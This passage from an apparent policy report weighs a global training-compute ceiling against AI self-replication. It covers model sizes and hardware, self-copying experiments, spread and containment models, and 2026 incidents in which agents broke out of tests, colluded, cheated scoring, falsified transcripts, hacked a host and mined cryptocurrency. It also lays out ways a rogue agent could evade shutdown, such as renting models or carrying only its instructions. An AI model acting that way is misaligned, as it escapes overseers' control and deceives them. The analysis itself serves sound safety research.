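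AI agents are also starting to do this kind of training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to improve basic models that averaged 7.5 per cent on a set of tests. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average to 17.1 per cent. The result was modest, and other models have since overtaken Opus 4.5, but it suggests that a shortage of skilled people will not limit small training runs for long.

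Counting inference would be harder still. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends that regulators take it into account, but a developer can't know how much computation other people will later spend on a published model. Governments could limit how much computation cloud companies provide to each customer, though an agent that had taken over the machines it runs on would ignore the limit.

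The remaining option is to set the ceiling lower from the start. Let e be the compute-equivalent gain that scaffolding, small training runs and extra inference will add to a model for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The ceiling L then has to satisfy

L < C* / e.

A fivefold gain would require a ceiling below a fifth of C*, and a hundredfold gain would require one below a hundredth. The ceiling also needs a margin for better training methods, but negotiators shouldn't simply multiply the two factors, because some estimates of training progress, such as MIRI's, already include gains from post-training. Negotiators would have to choose e without a reliable measurement for agents, and estimates for reasoning training alone range from 1 to 100.

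They could reduce the effect of that uncertainty by setting two ceilings. Models with published weights would need the full margin, because nobody could withdraw them after an unexpected improvement. A company that kept its weights secure and controlled how customers used the model could have a higher ceiling if it agreed to repeat the tests as scaffolding improved. This arrangement would fail if someone stole the weights.

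## How much hardware a copy needs

A ceiling on training compute tends to make models smaller, and smaller models run on more kinds of machine. The ceiling could therefore make a model less able to earn money or avoid a search, but give each copy more places to run. How much this matters depends on how closely a model's size follows its training compute, and on whether a rogue agent needs its own copy of the model.

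### From training compute to file size

The formula C ≈ 6ND has two unknowns on its right-hand side, so a ceiling on C does not fix the number of parameters N until someone chooses the amount of data D. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of compute. With D = 20N, the formula becomes

C ≈ 120N², so N ≈ √(C / 120).

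At 10^24 FLOP this gives about 91 billion parameters. Many developers now use far more data per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 36 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it used more than 1,300 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, N ≈ √(C / 6,000), so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has only about 13 billion parameters.

The table gives the results for dense models, with file sizes at four bits (half a byte) per parameter.

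| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters at 20 tokens each | File size | Parameters at 1,000 tokens each | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | **46 GB** | 13 billion | **6.5 GB** |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 144 GB | 41 billion | 20 GB |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 456 GB | 129 billion | 65 GB |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 1,440 GB | 408 billion | 204 GB |

A treaty that limits training compute only loosely limits the size of a model's file. Because parameter count grows with the square root of compute, lowering the ceiling a hundredfold makes the file only ten times smaller. Training on 1,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20 makes it seven times smaller with no change in compute.

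A ceiling would also move developers who want the most capable model the law allows back towards 20 tokens per parameter, and so towards the 46-gigabyte file, while those who want to sell cheap answers would stay near the 6.5-gigabyte one. Above the ceiling, a shortage of text pushes developers towards larger models, because training at 1,000 tokens per parameter with 10^26 FLOP would take 129 trillion tokens, more than three times the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example.

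### Fitting the file into memory

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 91 billion parameters takes up about 183 gigabytes. Quantisation makes the file smaller by rounding each weight to one of a few values. Four bits allow 16 values, and each small group of weights shares a scaling number that fits those values to the group's range. Rounding to four bits usually reduces accuracy a little, and rounding to fewer bits reduces it more. Anyone who has the weights can quantise them without retraining the model, so doing this would add almost nothing to the compute counted under a limit on training.

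A running model needs more memory than its file size suggests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a four-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The file took up 768 megabytes instead of the theoretical 500, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 gigabytes. A version with 4 billion parameters would have needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes, compared with a theoretical 2. Part of the extra memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is working on. Agents need a lot of memory for this because they keep long records of commands and their output.

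With some allowance for this, the 6.5- and 20-gigabyte files in the table fit on one RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The 46-gigabyte file is too large for that card but fits on one H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The 144-gigabyte file needs at least two H100s, and the 456-gigabyte file needs at least six, which in practice means a standard server with eight.

An agent can also use a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. To produce each token, a model has to read all its active weights, so when it answers one request at a time,

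tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active weights.

An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can generate at most 73 tokens a second with a dense 46-gigabyte model. A desktop computer whose main memory delivers 90 gigabytes a second could generate about two.

Sparse models change this trade-off. All their weights have to be in memory, but the machine reads only the active ones for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits, and the machine reads roughly 1.5 gigabytes per token, so the same desktop could in principle produce up to 60 tokens a second. Of the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade test, it is the only one that probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

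Sparse designs also allow large models within the compute limit. The earlier example, with 600 billion parameters and 40 billion of them active, would stay below 10^24 FLOP if its developer trained it on only 4 trillion tokens, but its file would take 300 gigabytes at four bits. Governments that wanted capped models to be small, or large, would have to regulate size separately.

### Anthropic's television boxes

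Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how little hardware a self-replicating agent could run on. Their study was the basis for Anthropic's October warning that small models may soon copy themselves across household devices such as Android TV boxes. The researchers expect such copies to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

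In their first experiment, the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

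That is barely enough for an agent to work. Anthropic estimates that this model would take 71 to 150 hours to prepare a device, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security firm Red Code. At 0.39 tokens a second, the model could write between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens in that time. The estimate for a 9-billion-parameter model is 28 to 51 hours.

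Data-centre hardware is much faster. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model of about the same total size, on a single A100 chip. Each successful copy took about 50 minutes on average, including the time to break into the next machine, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The Gemma estimate is 85 to 180 times as long. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare exactly, but a gap that large comes mostly from the hardware.

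The second experiment tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar devices. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. It worked out what to do on each one, much as the agents in the Toronto worm had. But Red Code reports that it installed Llama 3.1-8B, an older model of similar size, rather than a copy of itself.

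Agents could also leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. *SkillsBench* had found that models did worse with instructions they wrote before attempting a task, so the notes may have helped because they recorded real attempts. Red Code reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, made no measurable difference. If both results hold up, a small agent gains more from a few lines about the device it is using than from a stronger model's advice, and those notes need no extra hardware.

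In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman built a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

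### What the experiments leave out

No model in the study spread to hardware that it could run on. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Gemma ran on real TV boxes but did not spread from them. To replicate without a data centre, a model would need GLM-5.2's skill and roughly Gemma's size. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as acknowledging that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

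The researchers' rough estimate is that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. Small models have improved fast enough to make this plausible. But the tests were simplified, and each emulated device had a port that required no login. A model that matched GLM-5.2 would have shown only that it could spread through a network of similarly unprotected devices. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on what would happen outside the laboratory.

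Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, thought the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines were deliberately open. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

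Kurtzer's first two points matter little for a treaty, because a person could launch an open-weight model and tell it to spread. The open port is a more serious weakness, though assuming one is not absurd, since many real devices are evidently easy to take over. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, mentions Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. But the experiment does not show how often a small model would find such a device and get in.

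The separate server is the biggest gap on the question of hardware. An agent that depends on a server has a central point that somebody can switch off, and Zhou and Freeman say a device-based replicator would have no such point.

A compute ceiling can forbid a smaller model and allow a larger one. If each developer trained on 36 trillion tokens, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid Qwen3.5-9B but allow the larger Gemma4-26B-A4B, which, going by its name, has only about 4 billion active parameters.

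Even a very large population on such devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 H100s. These would cost about $1.25 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Two million boxes in groups of 15 would make about 133,000 agents, each writing 34,000 tokens a day. The agents could try many things at once, but each would think slowly, and together they could not train a competitive new model.

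Below a certain size, models become unreliable. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model wrote about 13 tokens a second, some 33 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes. It followed simple rules and turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33. But when told to control only three listed devices, it also produced a command for a garage light that was not on the list. The test was only six prompts on one evening, so it is weak evidence. Still, an agent that invents a device when switching on lights would probably not get far with a server it has never seen. A larger version might have done better, but it did not fit on the computer alongside its normal work.

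### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent can avoid the memory problem by leaving its weights in place and copying only its scaffolding, instructions and notes, which are text files that might take up 100 kilobytes. The copy runs on almost any machine with an internet connection and sends each request to a company that hosts a model.

| What the agent has to move | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second |
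|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding and instructions | 0.1 megabytes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| Small model at 10^24 FLOP | 6.5 GB | 9 minutes |
| Larger dense model at 10^24 FLOP | 46 GB | 1 hour |
| Dense model at 10^26 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 456 GB | 10 hours |

Renting a model is also usually cheaper than installing one. A provider uses one set of weights in memory to answer many customers at once, whereas an agent with its own chip pays for the whole chip even while waiting for a client to reply. A self-supporting agent would therefore have good reason to rent a model even if it could install one.

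Installing the weights also adds a step that can fail. The agents in the Toronto worm study failed more often when they had to start the model on the new machine than when the copy could use a shared pool. GLM-5.2 used the same division of labour to control the emulated devices remotely, with a large model in one place and small programs in many.

A negotiator can't judge how easily such agents could copy themselves from the size of the weights, because the agents can use the largest model that any provider will sell them. Under MIRI's draft agreement, that model could predate the treaty and have taken far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A ceiling on training compute would restrict these agents only by limiting how capable new models are.

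Agents that use a model through a provider are less independent, because the provider can close their accounts. An agent that uses an open-weight model can move to another host, but it still needs an account and a way to pay. Identity checks by model providers would therefore do more against these agents than a register of large chip clusters. However, some providers might not check, and an agent could use accounts stolen from real customers.

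An agent can also carry only its instructions and download public weights again for each new machine, which Zhou and Freeman mention as an alternative to copying the weights directly. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and could quarantine infected customers. But a download from a public website looks more like normal traffic. The website's owner can remove the file or block the request, but this works only until someone posts the file elsewhere.

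An agent could also rent hardware while its accounts last and keep the weights of a small model in reserve. The reserve model would only need to open a new account somewhere, not run the business, so the size of capped models matters even for an agent that normally rents.

### Whether larger models are easier to contain

Someone who mainly fears rogue copies could argue from this that a compute ceiling is a mistake. Nolan points out that very large models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down more easily. Some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2,500 gigabytes and needs 32 H100s, not counting working memory. At Segerie's price of a dollar an hour for each chip, one copy would have to earn about $280,000 a year to pay for its hardware. A copy on a single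 chip would need less than $9,000 a year.

MIRI's registration rule covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A 5-trillion-parameter model could not run normally on an unregistered cluster. The largest dense model in the 10^24 row of the table would fit on a single H100, so an unregistered cluster could hold 16 copies. Under a treaty with both a low ceiling and a register of clusters, inspectors would therefore monitor the large clusters, while the models the treaty permits could run on small, unregistered ones.

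This objection is right about individual models, but developers already make small models without a ceiling, because people want cheap models that run on their own machines. Without a ceiling, developers can also distil small models from much stronger ones, so the best model that fits on a given machine would probably be weaker under a ceiling. A ceiling might offset part of this difference by shifting some talent and money towards small models, though developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve them.

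The protection that a model's size gives is also temporary. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate covers general benchmarks and predates 2026 models. Nobody has measured the lag for replication or for surviving opposition.

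If the lag were also a year for ARA, governments would have roughly a year between the first model that could survive alone but needed a data centre and an equally capable one that ran on a home computer. They could use that time to secure devices and tighten identity checks, but they could not keep the capability inside data centres for good. A ceiling that stopped the first model would also delay the second, for as long as developers had no better methods for reaching the same ability with less compute.

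Large models may not stay in data centres in the meantime. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 456-gigabyte file in the table with little to spare. The TV boxes show that an agent can split a model across weak machines if it can tolerate the delay. A large model that escaped could also install smaller models on other machines, as Claude did with Qwen in the Palisade test, instead of copying its own weights to each one. It could then use its greater skill to keep them running.

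A model's size hinders replication most when the weights are secret, the model is too large for unregistered hardware, and providers can recognise and refuse a rogue customer. Open publication removes the first condition, and a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would make almost every new model small enough to run on unregistered hardware. Governments that chose this ceiling would have to rely on models being too weak to survive on their own, because finding hardware would no longer be much of an obstacle.

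## How dangerous self-replicating agents would be

Whether a worldwide limit on training is worth having depends on how much harm rogue agents would do. They could commit crimes and disrupt computer systems, as people already do. They could also form a population that nobody manages to remove. At worst, they could contribute to a wider loss of human control over AI by improving themselves or making other dangerous systems harder to stop.

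These harms require different abilities. An agent on rung 2 of the ladder, which can break into machines and copy itself, could do enormous damage even if defenders removed every copy within a week. A lasting population would have to survive opposition, which is rung 4. Loss of control probably requires more than ARA, because an agent that can pay for a server and stay hidden may still be far too weak to overpower a government.

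### How fast copies would have to spread

A population grows only if agents set up new copies faster than people remove old ones. If the number of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes, one copy becomes

N = 2^(t/d)

after t days. Anthropic's researchers expected a doubling time of days for agents on household devices. At five days, one copy becomes 64 in 30 days and about a million in 100 days. To hold the number steady, defenders must remove a fraction

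f = 1 − 2^(−1/d)

of the copies each day, which is about 13 per cent for a five-day doubling time. They would have to find the average copy within about a week of its creation.

The table starts with 1,000 copies and a doubling time of five days.

| Copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 64,000 |
| 5% | 13,700 |
| 10% | 2,700 |
| 13% | 980 |
| 20% | 79 |

Modest changes in the removal rate determine whether the population explodes or collapses, as do changes in how fast it replicates. To hold the population steady, defenders would have to remove half of all copies each day if the number doubled daily, but less than 7 per cent if it doubled every ten days. The required percentage is the same whatever the population's size, but defenders must find more copies in a larger population. Removing 13 per cent a day means finding about eight copies in a population of 64,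 and 130,000 in a population of a million.

This calculation treats all copies as equally easy to find. A few dormant copies on neglected machines could restart the growth after defenders removed nearly all the others.

Growth would also slow without any help from defenders. At a dollar an hour for each chip, 64 copies cost about $1,500 a day, and the bill doubles with the population. Copies that offer the same service compete with one another for clients. Agents that steal computing power avoid the bill, but eventually run out of suitable machines. Let K be the number of machines within their reach, r the rate at which copies spread while most of those machines are free, and m the rate at which defenders remove them. The population then levels off at

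N* = K(1 − m/r).

With two million machines in reach and a removal rate half the spreading rate, a million copies would remain indefinitely. Defenders could eliminate them by raising the removal rate above the spreading rate. They could also secure more machines, which leaves fewer in reach and usually slows the spread.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar model to attacks that spread between AI agents people already run. It assumes that 40,000 agents use the OpenClaw software, that each is in contact with five others per cycle, and that owners clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle. Its formula predicts that the infection would settle at 95 to 97 per cent of the agents. Owners would have to clear between two-thirds and four-fifths of infections each cycle to end the outbreak. The projection uses success rates from tests and assumes that owners rarely intervene, so it is better evidence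 of the danger of neglect than of what would happen after people noticed.

One model in the Palisade experiment was about 119 gigabytes, and outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving that much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself for now because it needs too many resources. A low ceiling on training compute would weaken these protections by making new models smaller.

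### Agents that cooperate

So far each copy has worked alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model what happens if agents pool their efforts to acquire machines. Let p be the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ the average number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ the share of agents lost during each attempt. Agents might be lost because they run out of money, lose access to a machine or attract a defender's attention. The population grows if

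p > μ/κ.

When agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on how many others there are, so a population of 1,000 grows only if a population of ten would. Cooperation changes this. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, a group of N succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where β measures how much a larger group helps.

In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but would need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace their losses, and β is only 0.035. So a group of 16 shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 grows, even though no agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

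By the same formula, if defenders increased losses by a quarter, the agents would need to succeed 25 per cent of the time, and the threshold would rise from 463 agents to about 2,900.

Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. Their model also assumes that large groups lose the same share of members as small ones, although a large group would probably be easier to detect. Still, they describe a danger that a ceiling on training compute does not address, because the ceiling limits how capable each model is but not how many agents run at once. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

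### What ordinary worms have done

Self-copying software has already caused great damage without AI. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering an internet address that the worm tried to contact before spreading.

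NotPetya followed in June. It spread from tax software used in Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Neither program could reason or change its methods, and most of the damage happened within days. Software can therefore cause a disaster without being close to capable of ARA.

Every copy of WannaCry used the same flaw and checked the same web address, weaknesses that an adaptive worm could avoid. The Toronto worm chose a separate approach for each machine, and Guan and colleagues note that it had no single point of failure. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that future malware could use AI for decisions that human hackers traditionally make, though not all experts think people should panic.

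Adapting would slow an agent's spread. WannaCry spread worldwide in a day, while a small AI model might need days to prepare a single household device. Defenders would have more time to react, but a single fix would be less likely to stop the outbreak.

It makes little difference to victims of crime or disruption whether the agents responsible have an owner. Watkins thinks criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a frontier model roaming the internet. A ceiling on training compute would do little to stop criminals from using existing models, and the Palisade results suggest that even a new model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could break into poorly protected machines.

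### What agents had done by late 2026

Oliver Sourbut, a researcher on *RepliBench*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out and full escape. In the incidents of 2026, breaking in meant entering a system without permission, and breaking out meant acting beyond the limits of a test or workplace. A full escape would leave an agent running where its developer could not stop it. News reports often describe break-ins and breakouts as full escapes.

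The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

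These agents broke out of their isolation and into another company's systems, which is the first half of rung 2. The investigators' main findings include no case of an agent setting up a copy of itself elsewhere, which would have completed the rung, or paying for its own computing. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators did not know why so many ended then, but the agents still depended on computing that OpenAI supplied.

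The incident is more worrying as evidence that agents can cooperate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes this kind of benefit, although here the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to replicate. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so a defender who relied on such records could miss some of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they thought were often unreliable.

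A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* blamed the design of the test, saying that people had rewarded the agents for reaching an objective, relaxed some security controls and underestimated the agents. The expert took the agents' skill seriously but saw no evidence that they had independently chosen to escape. This is a good reason not to infer from the attack that the agents wanted to survive. It is less reassuring about open-weight models, because a person could give one the objective of surviving.

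Other incidents that summer were similar. Fortune (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents using Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and deleting the evidence. Fake profiles could help an agent open accounts or avoid detection (rungs 3 and 4), but making them is only a small part of either rung. Anthropic also disclosed incidents from its own tests, which it attributed to a mistake in how the tests were set up. According to Common Dreams, the company stressed that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in any of them.

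Live Science reports that in a December 2025 study by researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining earns cryptocurrency in exchange for computation. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that no prompt had requested it. Security alerts led them to notice the activity, which they at first treated as an ordinary security incident.

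Mining is one of the skills an agent could use on rung 3, but this agent did not reach that rung. It used machines that the researchers were already paying for, and neither account describes it spending any proceeds on its upkeep or copying itself. The alerts also show one way detection could limit such agents, since mining uses a lot of computing power and produces recognisable network traffic.

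By October 2026 a malicious agent was doing something similar outside the laboratory. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it looking for exposed AI models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. That combines parts of rungs 2 and 3, but the agent has not escaped human control if criminals still direct it and collect the money.

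### Rogue deployments inside companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of AI companies' internal agents, covers mid-February to mid-March 2026. Four companies took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means to start one, might have a motive to try, and had an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

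METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. A small deployment would be close to rung 1, because the company already runs the model and the agents may have access to suitable machines. It would reach rung 2 if the agents first had to get past access controls. The agents had not reached rung 4, even with the advantage of starting inside a well-equipped company, because they could not have made their deployments highly robust.

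METR's conclusion is a judgement about what could have happened, not a report of an actual deployment. METR also admits the process was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and all could remove private details from the report. The conclusion is also getting old, since METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a new assessment for late 2026.

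### How people could stop rogue agents

Stopping an agent is fairly simple while it remains in a data centre, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). People have to find the machines and shut them down. This becomes much harder once copies have spread widely across personal computers. The paper suggests finding and fixing security flaws in advance and running publicity campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with rogue agents.

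Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes measures that become more severe as the danger grows. If an AI system were deliberately resisting control, authorities would first increase monitoring, isolate particular machines and perhaps use defensive AI. They could then divide or shut down networks and deny the system computing power. In the worst cases, they would shut down power supplies and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

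Even after the agents were contained, the outbreak could begin again if people restored the networks while dormant copies remained. Gruetzemacher therefore wants authorities to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions, and warns that this may be far harder when an AI system is resisting them than when people lost control by accident. A long shutdown could also interrupt supply chains and the electricity that medical equipment needs.

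*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main reasons it might fail | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power systems | Buildings shield equipment; covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions | Loss of electricity; nuclear retaliation |
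| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Many alternative connections; most large network operators are probably outside the United States | Disruption of finance, industry and public safety |
| Defensive AI that spreads by itself | It occupies the rogue AI's machines or deletes its copies | Nobody knows whether it could outcompete the rogue AI | People might lose control of the defensive AI too |

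Vermeer judges none of these options reliable, though the defensive AI seems more likely to work than the others. Shutting down the internet would contain the agents but not remove them, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

These findings apply to a far more dangerous system than an agent that has only reached ARA. Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that threatens humanity, operates around the world and can function without human maintainers. Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be the natural response to a small population of agents. Pessimistic findings about this extreme case therefore don't show that people would fail to contain an early outbreak.

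A lasting population of self-replicating agents is more plausible if the agents do only limited harm. No government would black out a continent to remove agents that commit fraud. If ordinary measures missed some copies and only ruinous measures could reach them, people would probably put up with the agents, and might then be unable to act quickly if the agents became more capable.

Recognising a serious attack could also take time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs of the scenario, they had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response. In a real attack, officials would also need to know whether a foreign government was responsible, because confronting another state is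 very different from disconnecting machines.

### Weighing the harm against a ceiling

In money terms, a ceiling is worthwhile in a given year if

Δp × H > B + E,

where Δp is the reduction it brings in the probability of a harm, H is the cost of that harm, B is the benefit people lose because better models do not exist, and E is the cost of enforcement. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of B or E for a worldwide ceiling, so the figures below only show how large the numbers would have to be.

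Crime and disruption alone are unlikely to justify a ceiling on training compute. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. A ceiling that reduced this by only 0.1 per cent would cost over $100 billion a year, as much as ten attacks on the scale of NotPetya. Adaptive agents might cause more damage than NotPetya did, but this would support a ceiling only if the ceiling prevented the damage, and criminals could keep using existing models. Repairing insecure machines would help against both ordinary criminals and rogue agents.

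Living with a lasting population of self-replicating agents might also cost less than preventing one. Suppose the population would double every five days if left alone, and defenders hold it at 100,000 copies by removing about 13,000 a day. At $100 per removal, they would spend about $470 million a year. Crimes by the remaining copies would add to this cost, perhaps greatly. But unless the agents improve faster than the defences, the total could remain well below the cost of a ceiling on training compute.

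Loss of control is different because the harm could be so large. If a catastrophe would cost 30 years of world output, a ceiling that costs 1 per cent of output a year would break even by reducing the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one in 3,000. Someone who also counts the lives of future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

Supporters and sceptics disagree by far more than that. Segerie estimates a 60 per cent chance of gradual, irreversible loss of control if agents reach fully adaptive ARA. On that estimate, even a small chance of reaching it would justify the ceiling in this example. Ngo expects models inside companies to pose much more serious dangers than rogue agents of roughly human ability. If so, preventing agents from escaping might reduce the total risk very little. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of human extinction enough to justify halting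 AI progress, but their figure refers to advanced AI in general, so an advocate of a line at ARA cannot attribute all of that risk to self-replicating agents.

The lost benefits would also grow over time. If the loss started at 0.1 per cent of today's world output and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, it would reach about $2 trillion a year after two decades. Lives would also be lost if a forbidden model would have helped to find a treatment. Enforcement would require inspectors and registers of chips, and pressuring states that refused to join could lead to conflict.

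Less burdensome precautions weaken the case for a ceiling, because only the risk that remains after them can justify the ceiling's burden. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is more politically practical than slowing AI development. Governments could give people physical means to switch off energy systems quickly, and prepare food and medicine supplies for a network shutdown. If leaders knew that the public could cope with a shutdown, they would be more willing to order one in time. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

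These precautions work best against agents that people can still contain. Gruetzemacher believes engineers could make some now-unrecoverable situations recoverable, though still very damaging, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superhuman AI could not get around. Nobody has tested this against such an AI. People who expect rogue agents to stay near human ability therefore have good reason to spend on defences first. The case for a cap on training compute is stronger if agents are expected to improve rapidly after escaping.

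## What number would follow and whether it would come too late

To tie a ceiling to replication, a negotiator has to turn test results into a single amount of compute. This means choosing the rung of the ladder that no lawful model should reach and deciding how hard testers will try to get a model there. The negotiator then finds the passing model that took the least compute to train, and divides that compute by margins for later improvements:

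L = C_pass / (e × g^T).

Here L is the ceiling, and C_pass is the lowest training compute of any model that passes. e is the gain from better scaffolding and other enhancements that take little compute, g is the yearly fall in the compute needed, and T is the number of years before the ceiling can change again.

### A worked example

At rung 2, an agent breaks into a machine and copies itself there. If passing means succeeding in about a third of attempts, only Qwen3.6-27B passes among the models in the Palisade tests with a compute estimate, and its training took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A fivefold gain from scaffolding lowers this to 1.2 × 10^24. A two-year margin divides that by 9 if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or by 36 if it falls sixfold, which puts the ceiling between 3.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

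Both figures are below the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers could still build a better model than GPT-3 under such a ceiling, because methods have improved a lot since 2020. But even the higher figure is only about what it took to train the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines.

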